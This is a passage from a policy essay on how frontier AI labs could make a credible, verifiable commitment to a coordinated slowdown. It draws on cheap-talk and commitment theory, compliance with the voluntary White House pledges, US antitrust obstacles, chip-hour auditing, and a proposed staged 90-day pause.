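Some opponents of regulation go further than the second-best argument and treat almost any safety rule as a threat to America's lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of rules like those in California and New York. It supposed that a company might spend $25 million testing a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or at most 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI labs suggested about 1%, to allow for staff, complexity and delay. Independent audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%.

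By the blog's estimate, America had ten times as much computing power as China, and this advantage was worth one to two years. Rules that added 2% to the cost of training would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. If each tenfold difference in computing power is worth the same amount of time, America's lead would shrink by three to six days.

Chip sales affect America's lead over China far more than testing does. Astral Codex Ten cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China freely. Politicians who oppose testing because of China but support those sales would give up more of that lead than they protect.

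The estimate is rough, and America's measured lead in models turned out to be shorter than one to two years. But even if the rules caused several times the estimated delay, it would still be only weeks. The blog also suggested that some rules could help America compete, since better data-centre security keeps out spies and chip tracking makes smuggling harder.

A real slowdown could still delay American labs significantly. The rules in the estimate mostly require companies to test their models and report what they find, whereas Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to build its successor. That is nearly as long as the three-month gap that Raschka measured. The wait would delay labs by less than its full length, but they would repeat it with every new frontier model. If China did not wait too, America would have to keep a lead large enough to absorb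 the delay each time.

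## Which commitments would make the stated preference believable

A developer that wants a joint slowdown has to persuade its rivals that it would slow down too. A promise alone does little to persuade them, because a company that planned to race would make the same promise. With the values used earlier, a company that races gets 8 if its rivals slow down and 4 if they don't, so even a company that plans to race benefits from persuading its rivals to slow down.

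### How much a statement can convey

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it requires no sacrifice and creates no obligation. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such statements can convey when a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls into, but can convey more when the two sides' preferences are more alike. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that the sender can reveal everything if the two want exactly the same thing, and that the receiver learns nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

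Suppose a company knows the best length for a slowdown, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. A regulator will choose the length after hearing from the company, which wants it to be 1.5 months shorter than the regulator does. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the company would understate it. The most the company can credibly say is whether the best length is above or below nine months. The regulator then chooses the middle of that range, 10.5 or 4.5 months. If the best length is exactly nine months, the company wants 7.5, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie about which side of nine months the best length falls on. If the company wanted the slowdown to be three or more months shorter than the regulator did, nothing it said would help the regulator.

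Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace. They gave little detail, as one should expect from statements that don't commit the speaker to anything.

### Tying hands and paying up front

Schelling (1956) described a way out of this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Arguing won't convince the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. His claim is now true, and he only has to show the seller the bet.

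Schelling pointed out that companies have a legal right to be sued, and that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because nobody would lend money to a company that they couldn't take to court.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can make a commitment credible. Leaders can tie their hands, so that backing down will hurt them later, for example because voters will punish them. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands.

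Tying hands also looks better for AI companies. Suppose a sincere company has the earlier values, while an insincere one gets 11 instead of 8 from racing alone. If everyone races, both get 4. If the sincere company persuades the others to slow down, it slows down too and gets 10, a gain of 6. If the insincere company persuades them, it keeps racing and gets 11, a gain of 7. The insincere company would therefore be willing to give up more to be believed, so a sincere one can't prove its sincerity merely by giving something up.

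Now suppose that any company that breaks its promise loses 2. Racing alone is then worth only 9 to the insincere company, less than the 10 it gets from slowing down with the others, so it keeps its promise. Its rivals no longer need to know whether it was sincere.

A sacrifice at the start can still be informative if it hurts a cheat more than an honest company. For example, a company that lets inspectors examine its computers risks some trade secrets if it is honest, but its whole plan if it is cheating. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two more kinds of cost, those paid in instalments and those the sender can later reduce. In his experiments, all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. Equipment for verifying a slowdown might be a reducible cost, since a company that buys it gets some of the value back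 if there is an agreement to verify.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a much harsher test, which Willison (2026) quoted. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research but would let everyone else do so. Howard argued that this would, by definition, stop the frontier from advancing. It would stop the leader, but a rival could use the leader's model to overtake it and so advance the frontier. An insincere leader would certainly refuse, but a sincere one might also refuse if it believed its rivals were less careful. The test is therefore better at exposing people who want to win than at identifying those who want everyone to slow down. Howard thinks AI research should be opened up rather than slowed down.

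These works suggest five tests for a commitment:

1. **A visible trigger.** Outsiders can tell when the promise applies. Schelling advised attaching commitments to visible acts, even if that means drawing a somewhat arbitrary line.
2. **An outside judge.** Somebody other than the company decides whether it has complied. Schelling wanted as little room for discretion as possible, because people who would rather not carry out a commitment will find reasons not to.
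3. **A penalty.** The company loses more by breaking the promise than it gains.
4. **A cost that a cheat would refuse.** Making the promise, or submitting to the checks, is much worse for a company that plans to break it.
5. **Terms for rivals.** The promise names the companies that must act in return, and says what they must do and by when.

### How companies have kept easier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole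 team resolved the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. xAI had not signed. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

The companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 23%, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The result is awkward for labs that worry about leakage, though Meta and some others had less reason to protect the weights they released publicly.

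A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Some scores could also be too high, since some companies got credit for labelling AI-generated images and sound even though they produced neither. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more precise and include a way for the public to verify them.

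The leading labs' scores of around 80% are fairly encouraging, but most of these promises were easy to keep. None required a company to stop training a model while its competitors continued, so the scores are weak evidence that the same companies would keep a promise to slow down.

### A published offer to named rivals

Anthropic's June 2026 statement about a conditional pause is the closest any lab has come to a public offer. But Anthropic named no rivals and set no date, so OpenAI couldn't accept it. The researcher Gary Marcus thought this was intentional. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, he said that Anthropic wanted to discuss a step it did not "actually plan to take", and he linked the statement to the company's plans to sell shares.

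Anthropic could publish an offer to pause that lists the companies that have to join, the activities that would stop, the length of the pause, and the auditor who would check compliance. If its rivals refused, Anthropic would lose only the ability to say that it was waiting for them. The offer would be informative because a company that only wanted to look concerned would risk having the others accept.

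The pause could begin when a model fails a test. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have fixed the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. This avoids stopping research that isn't dangerous. But a developer that wanted to keep going would have reason to test less thoroughly, so outsiders would have to run the tests.

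A lab could write such an offer in a few weeks. Arranging compliance checks would take longer, though METR already has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its remit at OpenAI is currently too narrow for it to tell whether the company has stopped training. The offer might also be illegal, which is the more immediate obstacle.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements, such as promises between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts might condemn a joint pause without hearing a justification, because it is a promise to stop developing and releasing products.

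The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead thought there was little risk if each lab decided for itself to pause, because the law applies only to agreements. A formal contract between the labs would carry the most risk. If each lab signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the labs would have a better defence, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

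Even if a court agreed to consider the labs' reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thought judges might be more sympathetic about a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the industry, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

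This conflicts with the five tests, because the clear terms, verification and penalties that make a pause believable are also excellent evidence that the companies have an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI), alleging that they had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption, and Lehane confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence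 that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence that they intended to.

The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement, and statements by several companies that they share a worry fall some way short of one. But Altman's statement is now slightly better evidence of sincerity, because it exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit.

By October, AI companies had gone beyond Amodei's narrow waiver and asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).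 Seeking both is a weak test of sincerity, because a company that wanted a slowdown and doubted that Congress would legislate would have good reason to do so.

Officials also see the race differently. In March, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and to have them overtake each other every week (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). A pause would stop the labs from overtaking each other.

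Few outside experts want a full exemption either. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Most of the competition specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not protect the labs from state attorneys general or private lawsuits like the one filed in September.

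Companies currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to the Mercatus Center, the government has withdrawn its 2000 guidelines on the subject, and in February 2026 it asked for comments on whether to replace them. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, nevertheless argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about sharing test results, which limits nobody's output. Constantin reported that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so the labs would have nobody there to ask for a waiver.

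### Contracts that outsiders can enforce

A lab can make a commitment without needing its competitors to agree by making its promise to a third party. It might deposit money with an independent foundation and forfeit it if an auditor found that the lab had broken its promise. Schelling's house buyer makes a similar commitment when he bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price, though the lab's promise would be about a training run.

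The deposit would have to be very large. If breaking a promise at the right moment added 1% to the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, a deposit of less than $14 billion would not deter the company. If the company kept its promise, it would get the deposit back and lose only the use of the money in the meantime. Even so, investors might object, and a smaller lab might not have the cash.

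Another weakness Schelling saw is that the other party to a bet can agree to cancel it. A company about to forfeit $14 billion could offer the foundation a great deal to do so. Schelling suggested betting with many people, because it is harder to renegotiate with all of them.

A company could instead write the promise into its legal charter and require an outside body's consent to change it. OpenAI's 2018 charter is only a statement of principles, despite its name. The terms would still be weak if only shareholders could sue to enforce them, since shareholders might profit from a breach, so the company would have to give an outsider that right too.

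A lab may have a simpler way to commit itself to a pause. Schelling observed that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. A lab can't sensibly destroy its computers, but it could lease most of them for three months to customers who only need to run existing models. Taking them back early would mean breaking contracts with hundreds of businesses, which would notice at once. The lab would also earn money during the pause, and a shortage of computing power would make customers easy to find. However, the lab could undermine the arrangement by secretly renting replacements elsewhere.

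Lawyers know how to draft deposit agreements, leases and charter terms, so these commitments could be ready within months. No frontier lab has publicly offered such a commitment for a slowdown.

### Limits on every developer

An act of Congress could do more than any contract. Felstead wrote that if a law required every developer to stop at a certain capability, the competition-law problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Courts could also enforce the law and penalize violators, so American companies would need less trust in each other.

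Laws have their own weaknesses as commitments. A later Congress can repeal them, and an administration that wants to win the race can decline to enforce them. A limit based on computing power would weaken as developers learned to do more with the same chips, while a limit based on capabilities would depend on the quality of the tests. Neither limit would bind a Chinese lab operating in China.

Schelling's essay suggests a way to use a law in negotiations with China. He noted that American negotiators have a firmer position when Congress has fixed it in advance, because their counterparts know the negotiators can't change it. Congress could pass a limit on frontier training that takes effect only when inspectors confirm that China has imposed an equivalent one. Chinese leaders might doubt the same offer in an essay by Amodei or a post by Trump, because either would be easier to withdraw than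 a statute.

A law of either kind is a long way off. Felstead saw no sign of one in June. In September, the White House was considering making its voluntary accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the accord covers controls and audits and does not limit the speed of development.

### Checking an agreement with China

An agreement with China would need checks that don't depend on anyone's honesty. Computing power is the most practical place to start. Each country would report its large data centres and the chips inside them, and check the other's totals against sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Inspectors would visit some sites and examine records of how the chips had been used. The reporting has a small precedent in Biden's executive order, which required American developers to report their largest training runs until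 Trump revoked it.

Suppose inspectors visit a random tenth of the declared sites each month. A country that cheats at one site for three months has a 73% chance (0.9 cubed) of escaping notice. If it cheats at ten sites, its chance falls to about 4%. Inspectors are therefore likely to discover a training run that needs many data centres but may well miss a small one. They will never find an undeclared site this way, so they also have to account for the chips.

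It can also be hard to tell what the chips are doing. A model generates huge amounts of text during reinforcement learning, and from outside the data center this can look much like answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to software records, and both governments would worry about spies.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states would never accept this. It adds that nobody could force a powerful country to stop cheating even if inspectors caught it, and that a working system would mean worldwide surveillance of computing.

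The objection about force is weaker than it looks, because the main penalty for cheating in an assurance game is that the other side starts racing again. That penalty is enough to deter cheating if inspectors detect it before the cheater gains a large lead. If detection takes a month, the honest country loses roughly a month. The objection about access is more serious, because a country that expected to win a secret race would have a good reason to refuse inspectors.

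Nobody could run such a system today. The AI workers who signed the July petition wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Reporting on chips and power could begin fairly soon, but inspections that protect secrets would take much longer. Spending on either would be modest evidence of sincerity, because the equipment is worth most to a country that expects an agreement.

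### The five tests applied

The newest terms in the table below come from the White House accord, whose six signatories set themselves deadlines in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They have until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January, they must have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

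| Commitment | Visible trigger | Outside judge | Penalty | Cost a cheat would refuse | Terms for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | No, it depends on a forecast | No | Criticism | No | Vague |
| Anthropic's promises to delay | Partly, since Anthropic decides when its models qualify | No | Criticism, perhaps a small fine | No | Describes rivals but doesn't name them |
| Anthropic's June statement on a pause | No | No | Criticism | No | Must stop verifiably, with no names or dates |
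| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Yes, they are already there | Partly, since Anthropic controls redactions | Bad publicity | Partly | Needs none |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Yes, on published dates | Partly, within a narrow scope | Bad publicity | Slightly | Needs none |
| White House accord | Yes, since December | Auditors that the companies choose | Criticism, the president's displeasure | No | The same for all six signatories |
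| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Partly, since Anthropic decides which models count | No | Criticism | Slightly | Needs none |

Of these commitments, Anthropic's use of outside evaluators does the most to make its stated preference believable, mainly because a company that planned to cheat would not want to give METR access. But the evaluators can only report what Anthropic does, and Anthropic has not promised them that it will slow down. It has separately promised to delay under certain conditions, but no outsider judges whether those conditions have been met. Anthropic could strengthen both commitments, and give up little, by letting METR make that judgment.

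### A conditional 90-day pause

Suppose Anthropic wants to make an offer that passes all five tests. It publishes a contract with an independent auditor and invites OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to sign identical ones within 30 days. It also sends the contract to the Justice Department and asks for a business review letter. If all four sign and the department doesn't object, the pause begins on a fixed date.

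For 90 days, the companies stop training new frontier models and stop using unreleased ones for research into AI capabilities. They can still serve customers, fix security problems and do safety research. Each company deposits 1% of its value. A company that cheats forfeits its deposit to a medical charity rather than its rivals, because payments between competitors would look even more like collusion.

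The 90 days consist of three 30-day stages, and nobody enters a new stage until the auditor has cleared everyone in the previous one. Schelling recommended dividing promises this way. When two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, either may be afraid to go first, but they can safely take turns giving small amounts.

Shorter stages reduce how much a company must trust the others. With the earlier values, a company that slows down alone loses 4 compared with racing, and needs to be 67% confident that the others will slow down too. If it would discover cheating after one stage instead of three, and so lose only a third as much, it would need to be only 40% confident.

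To verify the pause, the auditor compares the work that each company's chips could have done with the work in its records. A company with a million chips has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day stage. If the auditor accounts for 99% of them, 7.2 million are missing. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, that is enough for about 10^25 operations, the testing threshold in Anthropic's proposed law. So even a very good audit could miss a substantial training run, though probably not one large enough to produce a new frontier model. Evaluators who can read internal messages and talk to staff would have to look for what the audit missed.

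China is the largest difficulty. On 3 December, the best downloadable Chinese model was 93 days behind the American frontier by Raschka's measure, and a 90-day pause would use up nearly all of that lead if Chinese labs kept their pace. Anthropic could add a clause that ends the pause for everyone once the gap falls to 45 days, but on the same assumptions that would happen after 48 days. A full 90-day pause would then need either Chinese participation or a larger lead.

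Suppose that in the second stage the auditor can't account for 4% of one company's chip-hours. The company has five days to explain. If it can't, the auditor tells the other four that there has been a breach but gives no technical details. The company loses its deposit, and the others may resume work immediately, having lost at most a few weeks to the company that cheated.

The company might be innocent, since faulty software can also lose records. But the contract has to set a limit on missing records in advance, say 2%, and treat anything above it as a breach unless the records turn up in time. Schelling gave the example of an employer who agrees to treat a certain loss of stock as evidence of theft, because nobody can watch every employee. Some honest companies would lose money under such a rule, but if the auditor accepted plausible excuses, a company that planned to cheat would prepare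 one.
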